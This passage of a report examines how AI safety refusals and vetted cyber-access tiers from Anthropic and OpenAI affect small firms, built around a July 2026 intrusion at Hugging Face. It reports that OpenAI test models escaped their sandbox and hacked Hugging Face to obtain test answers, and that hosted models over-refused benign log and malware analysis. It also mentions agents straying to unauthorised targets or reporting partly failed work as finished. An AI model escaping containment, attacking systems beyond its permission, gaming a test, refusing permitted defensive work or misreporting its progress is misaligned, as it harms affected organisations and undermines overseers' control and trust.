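The best-documented refusal of this kind happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), some of its own models, which it was testing with reduced safeguards, had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test.

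Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes a log of more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions. The company's staff needed to work out the order of events, find out which passwords and access keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They planned to have AI agents go through the whole log.

The Hugging Face team first tried to analyze the intrusion with leading hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large volumes of attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channel the intruder used to control the compromised machines. The team then installed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and completed the analysis there. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than the usual days.

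Hugging Face did not name the hosted models until 27 July, when it published its technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). They were Claude Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT company noze. Hugging Face complains in the report that the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same way as launching one. The models may not have refused all of the work. *When the Defenders Got Locked Out*, a pseudonymous blog post from Onyx Digital Intelligence drafted with Claude, quotes the report as saying that they refused "a large part" of it.

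The refusals were an error by Anthropic's own standards, which list incident response and malware analysis as benign. They came about two weeks after Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier, which flags more harmless programming requests than the previous one. This classifier may also have blocked more investigators, but neither company has said that it caused the refusals at Hugging Face.

The case also shows that zero refusals for log analysis in the student contest means little. Hugging Face's staff were analysing logs too, but theirs were full of live attack commands. The kitchen-equipment firm's logs would look harmless to a classifier on most days, but they would look like an attack after a break-in, when the employee would most need help with them.

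The refused work mattered because the intruder had split up, scrambled and compressed much of its data. By noze's account, an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. With GLM-5.2, the team worked out the scrambling method and found the rest. A firm that stopped after the ordinary search would not have identified three-quarters of the stolen passwords and keys, and the intruder could have used any that still worked to come back.

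### Time lost and time saved

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI has published a figure for the delay. Cisco Talos says that switching models slowed the response, but not by how much. The intruder's last recorded action was on 13 July, after Hugging Face cut its network access, and the company announced the results of its analysis on 16 July. If work on the full log began after the cut-off, the failed attempts, the installation of GLM-5.2 and the analysis all took place within about three days. The refusals therefore probably delayed the response by hours, or a day or two at most.

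On that timetable, the intruder was already out when the model refused. The refusals could still have done harm by delaying the discovery of which keys to replace, but an earlier failure may have done more. Hugging Face's monitoring detected signs of the attack while it was happening, but noze reports that the system did not make the alert urgent enough. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes, on any day of the week.

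Refusals were only one reason to run a model privately, and some investigators would do so even if hosted models never refused. The logs contained working credentials, and running GLM-5.2 privately kept them on Hugging Face's systems. DeGrazia adds in *When Frontier Models Say No* that hosted services limit how much data a customer can send and can be expensive for large volumes. DeGrazia teaches a course on using local models for this work, but still recommends hosted models for some tasks.

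A low refusal rate can still disrupt a long investigation. Suppose an agent reads 17,000 log entries in batches of 100, and a classifier blocks 5% of the batches. Eight or nine of the agent's 170 requests fail, leaving about 850 entries unread. Someone has to read those by hand or accept gaps in the timeline, and the blocked entries are likely to be the ones that look most like an attack. Hugging Face knew that the models had refused, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated agent may not rephrase a refused request as a person would, and may report the job as finished although part of it failed.

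Refusals also tend to cluster among similar requests. In the student contest, the models refused 32.7% of the requests most similar to a refused one, against 12.3% of those most similar to an answered one. Someone configuring firewalls all day may never be refused, while someone analyzing malware is refused several times in a row. An average rate therefore understates how much refusals hinder a firm in the middle of an incident and overstates it for a firm doing routine maintenance.

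### Reactions to the breach

Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised having a private model tested and ready before an incident, and said it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026) that defenders in an active incident cannot risk using tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that get their accounts flagged. Forlini notes that Delangue's business is built around open models and that he has opposed restricting them before. Sacks argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a wider fear that safeguards on American models will drive customers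 to Chinese competitors.

The breach is weak support for removing safeguards altogether. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) points out that the models that broke in were running with safeguards that OpenAI had deliberately reduced. The case for letting investigators use models to read attack logs is much stronger, because explaining an attack that has already happened gives a criminal little new ability. A provider could allow that work and still refuse to write exploits, if its classifier could reliably tell the two apart.

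### Who could have done the same

Hugging Face could switch models within days because working with open-weight models is its business. Cisco Talos doubts that most organisations could do the same, because they lack the processors and the staff. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, would be good enough for a small firm without a server full of specialised processors. Another replied that GLM-5.2 itself would run on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, without being very expensive. Neither reader described testing a model on a real incident.

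Even if the hardware were affordable, the employee at the kitchen-equipment firm would have to install the model, feed it the logs safely and notice when its answers were wrong, while the shop was offline. Hugging Face worked around the refusal, but the same refusal could leave this firm with no AI help for that part of the work. It would then have to pay an outside investigator or rebuild the server without knowing what the intruder took. The loss is smaller if the firm would have hired an investigator anyway, as a firm with one part-time IT person might after any serious break-in.

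Advance approval might have spared Hugging Face the problem. OpenAI added the company to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme only after the breach, and encouraged other defenders to apply. OpenAI's approval would not have removed the filters on Claude, which Anthropic controls through a separate scheme. Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure whether it had applied to Anthropic's scheme.

SecureWorld reports that Diana Kelley, security chief at the AI security company Noma Security, went further and argued that no leading provider offered investigators a verified way past the safeguards. That is too strong, since Helton had obtained Anthropic's approval for dual-use work three months earlier. But the approval took a few days, about as long as Hugging Face needed for its first analysis. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem*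 (2026), makes the same point about timing in an article for the training institute SANS: "An exception process is not a fallback". A firm that applies only after a break-in may not get approval until the urgent work is over.

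## Which models are gated and who can get access

In April 2026, Anthropic began gating its strongest model, giving access only to users it chose. Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April, gave a group of organisations access to the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview so that they could prepare their defences. Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026) that those three companies were among the first users. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the project started with about 50 participants. The 150 that joined in June included power, water, healthcare and communications companies.

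Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a wider release needed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them. Until then, it would give priority to essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. There is a good argument for that order, because a fix to widely used software protects every firm that installs it. But it left ordinary small businesses with no obvious way to get access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, which a small business is poorly placed to do.

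OpenAI took applications from the start. When it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, individuals could verify their identity on a web page. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber for users with the highest level of approval. OpenAI said the expanded scheme was meant for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*.

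Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. On 6 October, it reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers that security professionals can apply for (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Glasswing members move into the highest tier without a new review for current models. OpenAI had divided its scheme, now named Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates at the time.

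### The rules in December 2026

The table combines the current rules of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Access | Who may apply | Main checks | What the user pays for | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard use, either company | Anyone, without applying | None specific to security | An ordinary plan or usage charges | Code review, patching, sorting alerts |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults applying for themselves; organisations | Individuals: identity check, secured account, hardware key. Organisations: review of the firm and its security work | Individuals: an eligible paid plan | For defensive work, fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol |
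| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification, access controls | Use of the models, at OpenAI's listed rates | GPT-5.6-Cyber; fewer refusals on general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra; penetration tests and exploit work |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations that already have Red | A further approval for this model and a check of the security set-up | Use of the model | A newer model for finding flaws and proving that they are exploitable |
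| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID; for organisations, also a registration number; a description of the work; secure sign-in | Any paid plan, with extra usage credits for Mythos on the Pro plan | Mythos 5.2 and other models for incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Proof of testing work, background checks on staff, company-controlled devices | An Enterprise plan or usage charges | The same models for penetration tests and exploit development |
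| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, for up to 25 users | A detailed review with the US government, and stricter device security | An Enterprise plan or usage charges | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

Neither company lists a separate fee for approval. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* refers approved users to OpenAI's ordinary developer price list. OpenAI also warns that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access.

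Anthropic's tiers differ mainly in the tasks they allow. All three include Mythos 5.2, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.2, so an independent researcher on the Pro plan can apply to use it for malware analysis. In April, Anthropic had reserved its Mythos model for about 50 organisations. The wider access weakens the complaint that smaller firms cannot get gated models, at least for defensive work.

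OpenAI restricts both tasks and models. Blue does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, or on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. Customers with Blue can still use those models, but they have to switch to an older one, such as GPT-6 Sol, to get fewer refusals. During an investigation, they might have to choose between a stronger model that may refuse and a weaker one that is more likely to answer.

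OpenAI has promised to close this gap since before Astra's release. In *Path to Astra*, it planned to give the model's advanced security abilities to a group of testers first and extend them to Blue afterwards. In November, Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* that OpenAI was extending early access through Blue to more organisations and individual researchers. But the company's current rules allow reduced refusals on Astra only for Red and describe the extension to Blue as work in progress, so an ordinary applicant should not expect reduced refusals yet.

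OpenAI has also narrowed access for individuals. When it introduced the two tiers in August, it said both were open to approved individuals. It now accepts applications for Red only from organisations, although it says some individuals may have access as an exception. A self-employed penetration tester can apply for Blue, but Blue is not meant for penetration testing.

### Work that needs no approval

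Anyone can use the public models for much of a small firm's routine security work. Anthropic lists reviewing code, patching known problems and sorting security alerts. Its October rules also included threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system) and searching one's own source code for vulnerabilities. OpenAI's list for standard use is similar and adds general defensive work.

The employee at the kitchen-equipment firm therefore needs no special access to ask a public model to check the program that connects the shop to the stockroom, explain an alert or plan the PHP update. Filters may still block some of these requests by mistake.

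A firm without approval may get help with incident response and malware analysis, but it cannot rely on it. Anthropic put both tasks on its benign list in July, so a block was probably an error. In October it warned that its safety classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on the public models, and advised professionals to apply for approval if the classifiers blocked their work. It now lists both tasks under Defense Access.

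Anthropic said in its October announcement that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". This usually affects small firms less than it affects security professionals, because much of a professional's work resembles an attack. The employee who handles security at a small firm spends most of their security hours on updates, settings and reviews of the firm's own code. But on the day after a break-in, that employee needs the same help as a professional.

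### OpenAI's completion test

The access gap is the difference between the security help an ordinary customer gets from AI models and the help an approved one gets. OpenAI put a figure on it for attack-like work in the August test described earlier:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard use | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, with Red | 57.3% |
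| GPT-5.6-Cyber, with Red | 95.0% |

Out of 200 such requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber would complete 190, while Sol would complete three, or four with Blue. Approved users had faced refusals too. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the older model built for them, turned down more than two requests in five, and security researchers had complained about it.

The 1.5% figure is weak evidence about ordinary defence, because the requests are openly offensive. The request for a Mac cookie reader, for example, mentions no client or security test. It has almost nothing in common with a question about whether Ubuntu's version of PHP contains the latest fix. The test also measures how often a model responds, not whether its code works.

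How much the gap matters depends on how often someone makes such requests. Suppose a firm makes 100 security requests a month and one of them is of this advanced kind. At OpenAI's rates, replacing Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber would give the firm about one more answer a month. A penetration tester who makes the same number of requests, half of them advanced, would get 47 more.

Blue adds only half a percentage point in this test, which does not cover the defensive tasks OpenAI offers Blue for. Comparing completion rates on those tasks would show more about its value to a smaller firm.

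### More permission, but not always more skill

An approved user does not necessarily get a more capable model. OpenAI also compared GPT-5.6-Cyber with Sol on four tests of security skill, and each model came out ahead on two:

| Test | Task | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Test of new vulnerabilities | Find unknown flaws and judge how serious they are | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
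| Discovery and report writing | Find flaws in a program and write a useful report | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| ExploitBench | Turn a flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, into a full exploit | GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI believes the cyber model lost marks for its reports because they were sometimes shorter and less detailed. The general model might therefore suit a firm better if it wants a clear explanation of a flaw in its web shop. On ExploitBench, Sol did best when each model could take 300 turns, and its lead narrowed at 600.

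Sol's success on ExploitBench also makes its 2.0% completion rate harder to interpret. Sol had Blue access in both tests, but it wrote exploits on ExploitBench and refused nearly every request in the other test. This is probably because ExploitBench sets a research task in an isolated environment, whereas the cookie request looks like an order for a finished hacking tool. If so, Sol's refusals depend heavily on how a user presents the work, and Blue users can sometimes get help with an exploit despite the 2.0% rate.

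The newest pair of models also differ little in skill. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, is a version of GPT-6 Astra with extra training for vulnerability research. OpenAI rates both models "Critical", its highest risk level for cybersecurity. Riley reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Cyber better than Astra on most security tasks, while Irregular, an AI security lab, found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. Neither could break into the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's tests. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so approval unlocked abilities that the public model already had.

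OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. In a test that surrounded the real task with easy but off-limits targets, it attacked one of them in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With safety instructions added, OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber. If the kitchen-equipment firm's live shop shares a rented server with other businesses, an agent testing the shop could stray and break into their systems. But the firm is unlikely to get GPT-6 Cyber, since it would need Red and then a second approval. OpenAI first offered the model to selected customers and planned to reach all Red customers within weeks.

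### The kitchen-equipment firm applies

Suppose the 40-person firm pays for Claude's Team plan and wants approval before its next emergency. Anthropic limits Team customers to Defense Access, which covers the tasks the firm would need after a break-in. An owner of the account must apply on behalf of the firm, preferably from a company email address. Besides the photo ID and registration number, Anthropic may ask the owner for a live selfie. These requirements should not be hard for a legitimate business to meet.

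Describing the firm's security work is harder. Anthropic intends Defense Access for security teams and "other employees who regularly do security work". Someone who installs updates and reads logs every week seems to fit, even with other duties. Anthropic sets no minimum size, but it warned in October that organisations may be ineligible if their main business falls outside the programme's defensive scope. The warning is more likely aimed at companies that sell hacking or surveillance tools than at ordinary businesses, because the programme explicitly covers work on an organisation's own systems. Read literally, though, it could exclude a seller of kitchen equipment. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to share its access, so a firm's location may count against it.

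The firm must confirm that its users sign in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic requires a phishing-resistant method, such as a physical security key, so that a fake login page cannot capture and reuse the proof. The programme also bans long-lived access keys for software from that date, but employees who only use Claude through its chat window have no such keys to replace.

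The new sign-in rule may be more work for the kitchen-equipment firm than for a larger company. Access on a Team plan applies to every user, and everyone added to the programme must meet its security requirements. If 15 people at the firm use Claude, all 15 probably need the stronger sign-in, even if only one of them investigates malware. Claude Console, Anthropic's service for programmers, lets an administrator restrict access to one workspace, but someone has to set that up.

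Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and a firm it turns down can reapply after seven days. On the Team plan, access turns on automatically after approval. In Anthropic's October rules, the target for a decision was seven business days. If the firm had applied on 21 October, when PHP released its PHP2Shell fixes, Anthropic would have had until 30 October to reply under that target, or until 23 October under the current one. Either way, the approval would have come after the first attacks, though perhaps in time to help investigate one.

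The employee could apply to OpenAI for Blue as an individual, or the firm could apply as an organisation. An individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware key, a small physical device used for signing in. OpenAI also requires a second secure sign-in method and turns off passwords and email recovery. An employee who loses both sign-in methods and the recovery keys may lose the account permanently, so the firm needs a spare key and a safe place to keep it.

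An organisation may have to describe its security capabilities and the work it wants to do. OpenAI considers several factors, including the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. A shop with one part-time IT person has much less to offer there than a company that maintains widely used software, even if the shop needs the help more. This criterion could put small applicants at a disadvantage, although OpenAI has no rule against them.

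After approval, someone still has to turn Daybreak on. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, it is off by default, and requests get the standard safeguards until the user turns it on. An employee who first uses Daybreak during a break-in could easily forget to do this and conclude that the approval had made no difference.

OpenAI and Anthropic also set different limits on the PHP2Shell check. OpenAI lists exploit validation (checking that an exploit works) under Red and patch validation under Blue. The employee may therefore get help confirming that an exploit fails on the repaired server, but not that it works on an unrepaired copy, even though both checks could use the same code. Anthropic includes vulnerability validation in Defense Access and lists validating exploits as an example of work that may need approval. It puts developing new exploits under Red Team Access. The firm would probably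 do better to apply to Anthropic for this job.

### Its managed security provider applies

Suppose instead that the firm pays a managed security provider to watch its systems and investigate break-ins. By default, approval from either company covers only internal work, so the provider cannot use Defense Access for customers on that approval alone. Anthropic can remove a provider from the programme for serving customers without explicit permission.

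The ban has an exception for managed services that Anthropic approves. Once the provider has a tier, it can submit a second application for this approval. The provider must describe how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, name a security contact, and have a company officer sign off. Its own staff must operate Claude and review the results. The kitchen-equipment firm may receive a finished report or repaired code, but it may not prompt the model or see its raw answers.

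Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, so a provider that starts with Defense Access could have both approvals in nine or ten days if each review meets its target. The provider then needs another approval for each additional service, but apparently not for each customer. With two applications, it could therefore use a gated model to benefit 200 small customers, which would otherwise each have to prove who they are and what security work they do. Going through a provider is probably the most realistic route for firms that have no one to operate the model.

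A provider that also performs penetration tests needs Red Team Access, which is harder to get. Anthropic accepts any one of several credentials in the company's own name, such as full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller testing company without such a credential must meet four conditions:

- a business registration at least a year old;
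- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security;
- a client reference, test report or statement of work from the past 12 months.

A consultancy with only one certified tester would fail the third condition unless it has one of the other credentials. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, but says that high demand is causing longer waits. While applicants wait, it gives them access to any lower tier they qualify for. The kitchen-equipment firm cannot help by applying on its tester's behalf, because Anthropic wants the testing company itself to apply.

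Anthropic's requirement that participants let it retain data, so that it can watch for misuse, may be another obstacle. It exempts some organisations, but only for internal work. A provider whose contracts forbid storing customers' logs with an outside company would have to renegotiate those contracts or use another tool.

OpenAI's rules are harder to apply to a provider. They allow tests of someone else's systems with the owner's explicit permission, but they restrict Daybreak to approved internal use and forbid extending it to customers or customer-facing work. A consultant who runs the model privately and sends the client a written report might satisfy the first rule and break the second. OpenAI directs anyone with outward-facing work to a separate partner programme, so a careful provider would ask there before using Daybreak for a client.

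### When access ends

Approved users can later lose some or all of their access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI gave individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet its hardware-key requirement or lose access, and it will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its service for programmers on 1 February 2027. Firms can plan for these changes because they control their own conduct and OpenAI announced its dates in advance.

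On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, which led Anthropic to suspend both for everyone. Approved defenders lost access to Mythos 5, although the Amazon report that prompted the order concerned the safeguards on Fable 5.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the restriction. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). His claim proved too strong, because the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic later opened its strongest models to far more defenders. However, the restriction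 still set a precedent for withdrawing access suddenly.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the US government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, when Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad. A European company that had passed Anthropic's checks could therefore still have had to wait for US government approval.

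The suspension probably did little direct harm to small firms. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few could have depended on it yet, and the order did not cover older models such as Opus 4.8. A similar order now could do more damage because managed security providers have been able to build services on Mythos since October. If one of them lost the model during an investigation, all of its small customers would lose that help on the same day.

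## What small and mid-sized firms face and can do for themselves

A British firm with 40 employees has an almost even chance of noticing a cyberattack in any given year, and the attack is usually a fraudulent email. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK science ministry (DSIT), is the best source on this because the ministry interviewed a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 instead of counting those that had called for help.

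| Share of UK businesses that | 1–9 staff | 10–49 staff | 50–249 staff | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| Were victims of a cybercrime | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |
| Gave staff security training | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Have an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |

The first row includes attempts that failed. The second uses the legal definition of computer crime, but 93% of the victims had suffered phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks someone. Only 3% of all businesses were victims of a cybercrime other than phishing. DSIT could count only the attacks that firms noticed and were willing to report, and it suggests that smaller firms may report fewer because they monitor their systems less closely. The survey covers only the UK and excludes sole traders.

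Few smaller firms have anyone trained to deal with an attack. According to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, organisations with fewer than 50 staff typically employ no security or IT professional. In firms with 10 to 49 staff, a general office manager was most often in charge of security. The kitchen-equipment firm is better off than many because it has an employee who looks after the computers part-time.

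Many businesses are also poorly prepared. Only 34% have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, 47% use two-factor sign-in somewhere, and 25% have a formal incident response plan. Among firms with 50 to 249 staff, 57% have such a plan. A plan may be of little use if nobody has practised it, and one small firm told the interviewers that its plan was in the staff handbook but "we haven't tested it at all".

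### A typical cost of nothing, or £195,000

Estimates of what an attack costs range from nothing to six figures, mainly because they count different events.

Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analysed about 70,000 American cyber insurance claims from 2019 to October 2025, and defines small and mid-sized firms as those with annual revenue under $25 million. Chubb's *Cyber Claims Report* covers the insurer's European and British customers with revenue under $100 million. Computer Weekly (2026) cites a much higher average from British government research, which ministers used in a campaign to persuade firms to protect themselves.

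| Source | Event counted | Typical cost | Expensive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, firms with under 50 staff | The year's most disruptive attack, even if it failed | Median £0 | Top 5%: £4,000 or more |
| DSIT, same group | The same, if it caused loss or disruption | Median £560 | Top 5%: £14,440 or more |
| Verizon, US firms | An insurance claim with a recorded loss | Median about $38,000 | Top 2.5%: about $1 million or more |
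| Chubb, Europe and UK | An insurance claim | Average $82,621 | Not given |
| UK government research cited by Computer Weekly | An incident | Average £195,000 | Not given |

A few disasters can pull the average loss far above the median, which is the middle case. The insurance figures also include only events bad enough for a firm to make a claim. Verizon left out claims below the customer's deductible, which raises its median, but it could not count uninsured losses, which lowers it.

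Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, targeted 1% of businesses in the British survey but accounts for 39% of the claims from small firms in Verizon's data. Most firms will not face it in a given year, but one that does may lose a lot. In the worst 2.5% of cases, a small firm lost more than 7% of its annual revenue. The equivalent share for larger companies was no more than 2%.

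### How intruders get in

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers incidents from October 2024 to November 2025, including 7,152 confirmed breaches at small and mid-sized businesses. The report apparently defines these as businesses with fewer than 1,000 employees, the cut-off given in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, so many of the firms are larger than the EU definition allows. Intruders got in through a software vulnerability in 26% of these breaches, stolen or guessed passwords in 13% and phishing in 9%. The executive summary gives no entry route for the rest, which make up just over half.

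These cases come from investigators, insurers and police, not from a random sample. Almost every small-firm incident in the set was a confirmed breach, so the data cannot be used to estimate how often attackers try. Phishing reached 38% of British businesses, but attackers used it to get in in only 9% of the small-firm breaches, probably because most fraudulent emails fail.

The Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* quotes a passage from the full Verizon report that calls many of the attacks on small firms opportunistic. Industry and revenue mattered less than whether a victim had compromised passwords (38%) or unpatched flaws in devices at the edge of its network, such as firewalls (29%). The password share is almost three times the 13% above, so the two figures probably cover different sets of cases.

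To judge what refusals cost a firm, it helps to sort these problems by the kind of help that would solve them:

| What would help | Problems at the firm | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Basic measures | Stolen passwords, most phishing, invoices with a criminal's bank details, flaws that already have an update | Two-factor sign-in, a phone call before changing bank details, automatic updates, backups |
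| Public AI models | Doubt about whether an update applies, bad firewall settings, puzzling alerts, mistakes in the firm's own code | Explanations, step-by-step instructions, code review |
| Tasks that models often refuse | A flaw the firm cannot patch yet, doubt about whether a repair worked, an unknown program left by an intruder | Exploit validation, penetration testing, malware analysis |

Basic measures address much of the danger. For example, 19% of small firms' claims in Verizon's study concern business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier and asks the victim to pay into a new account. The messages may contain no malware or malicious link for an AI model to analyze. Calling the supplier on a known number would stop many of these frauds.

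Basic measures sometimes fail. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found that email phishing had fallen to 6% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025, while phishing by telephone had risen to 11%. Kutscher (2026), who runs Mandiant's consulting business, explains in *M-Trends 2026* that callers persuade company help desks to let them past two-factor sign-in. Having an exploit would not help a firm stop these calls either. Kutscher still attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures.

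Malware analysis differs from the other refused tasks because a firm may need it however the intruder got in. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password can still leave an unknown program on the server. Response and recovery make up 40% of small firms' known losses in Verizon's claims data, more than any other category. An AI model that reliably read malware and attack logs could reduce part of those losses, so refusals of malware analysis seem the most likely to cost an ordinary firm money.

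Many small firms were not asking AI models for security help, so refusals could not hurt them directly. Only 31% of the businesses in the British survey were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and most of those interviewed in depth said they did not use it for defence. Use has probably grown since late 2025.

### Buying security instead of doing it

Most small firms get their security from other companies. The maker of their accounting program writes its updates, and a cloud service repairs its own servers but leaves the customer to look after accounts, passwords and settings. Outside providers do much of the remaining work. In Britain, 64% of firms with 10 to 49 staff have an outside provider, compared with 42% of large companies, which can employ their own specialists. Some of these providers are probably general IT contractors who do not watch for intruders at night.

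Businesses rarely check the security of the software and suppliers they rely on. In the British survey, 38% said security was not a major concern when buying software because they chose established companies, and only 15% had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. That trust is understandable, since an office manager cannot inspect a cloud company's servers, but third parties were involved in 55% of the small-firm breaches in Verizon's report. Only 23% of the outside companies whose cloud accounts Verizon tracked had fully fixed missing or badly configured two-factor sign-in.

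Insurance is another way to buy help. Among firms with 10 to 49 staff, 55% have some cover against cyberattacks, usually as part of a wider policy. The only IT person at a medium-sized wholesaler or retailer told interviewers that the firm took out cover "mainly because I'm just on my own" and wanted professional advice. An insured firm like this may never need to ask a chatbot to analyse malware, because it can ask its insurer for an investigator.

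Few small firms would run a penetration test themselves. Only 13% of all British businesses had one in the previous year, whether by their own staff or a contractor. A useful test requires someone who can attack the firm's web shop without breaking it, permission from the company that hosts the shop, and time to fix whatever the test finds. A firm that already knows it is three months behind on updates would do better to install them than to pay someone to prove that an intruder could get in.

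If a model refuses exploit work, an ordinary firm is most likely to be affected through a supplier. Its software vendor may take longer to find a flaw, or a security tester may need more days for the same job and charge for them. Larger suppliers can qualify for verified access more easily, so restricted access affects small suppliers most.

### The case for older models and basic measures

At the end of June 2026, when the US government was still restricting Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, several security specialists told Axios that companies did not need the most advanced models to defend themselves. Phil Venables, an investor and former security chief of Google Cloud, said several leading models were good at finding bugs before Mythos appeared. A company that panicked about being left out could run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on its own code and would find plenty to fix.

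Aisle, a security company that combines several models, found six of 18 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, while Mythos Preview found one. This shows that a skilled team can find serious flaws without the most restricted model. However, Aisle sells this kind of service, and the test was small, covering one batch of flaws in one program. The result also depends on who searched and how much effort they made.

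Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC made a broader argument that applies better to firms with no code of their own. She advised companies to concentrate on the fundamentals whether or not they have access: controlling who can reach which data, keeping sign-in rules up to date and managing vulnerabilities properly. Two-thirds of British businesses have no policy of patching within two weeks, so most still have much of this work to do.

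Venables's point about capability does not address the critics' complaint, though, which is that models refuse requests. An older model such as Opus 4.8 may be able to read an intruder's program but still refuse to. His advice therefore works well for a firm checking its source code, which public models now generally allow, but less well for one investigating a break-in. Adamski acknowledged that many mid-sized companies lack the resources to keep up with AI-assisted attacks. An office manager who is told to manage vulnerabilities properly still needs the time to do it.

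### From announcement to exploitation

The main reply to the argument for basic measures is that AI helps attackers turn a newly announced flaw into a working exploit before most firms have installed the update. Several companies measure this interval, and their results look contradictory:

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Average time to exploitation in 2025 | About 7 days before the patch |
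| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to the US government's list of exploited flaws, in 2025 | 5 days, down from 8.5 |
| Rapid7 | Share of exploitation that starts within a week of disclosure, third quarter of 2026 | 71% |
| VulnCheck | Median time from publication to known exploitation, first half of 2026 | 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 |

The Mandiant figure is in Kutscher's summary. Google's researchers measured an average of 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Some flaws are exploited long before they are patched, which can pull the average below zero, so a negative average does not mean that attackers are using a typical flaw a week before its patch. The five-day median comes from Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), which focuses on serious, newly disclosed flaws. *71%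 of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) is the source of the 71% figure.

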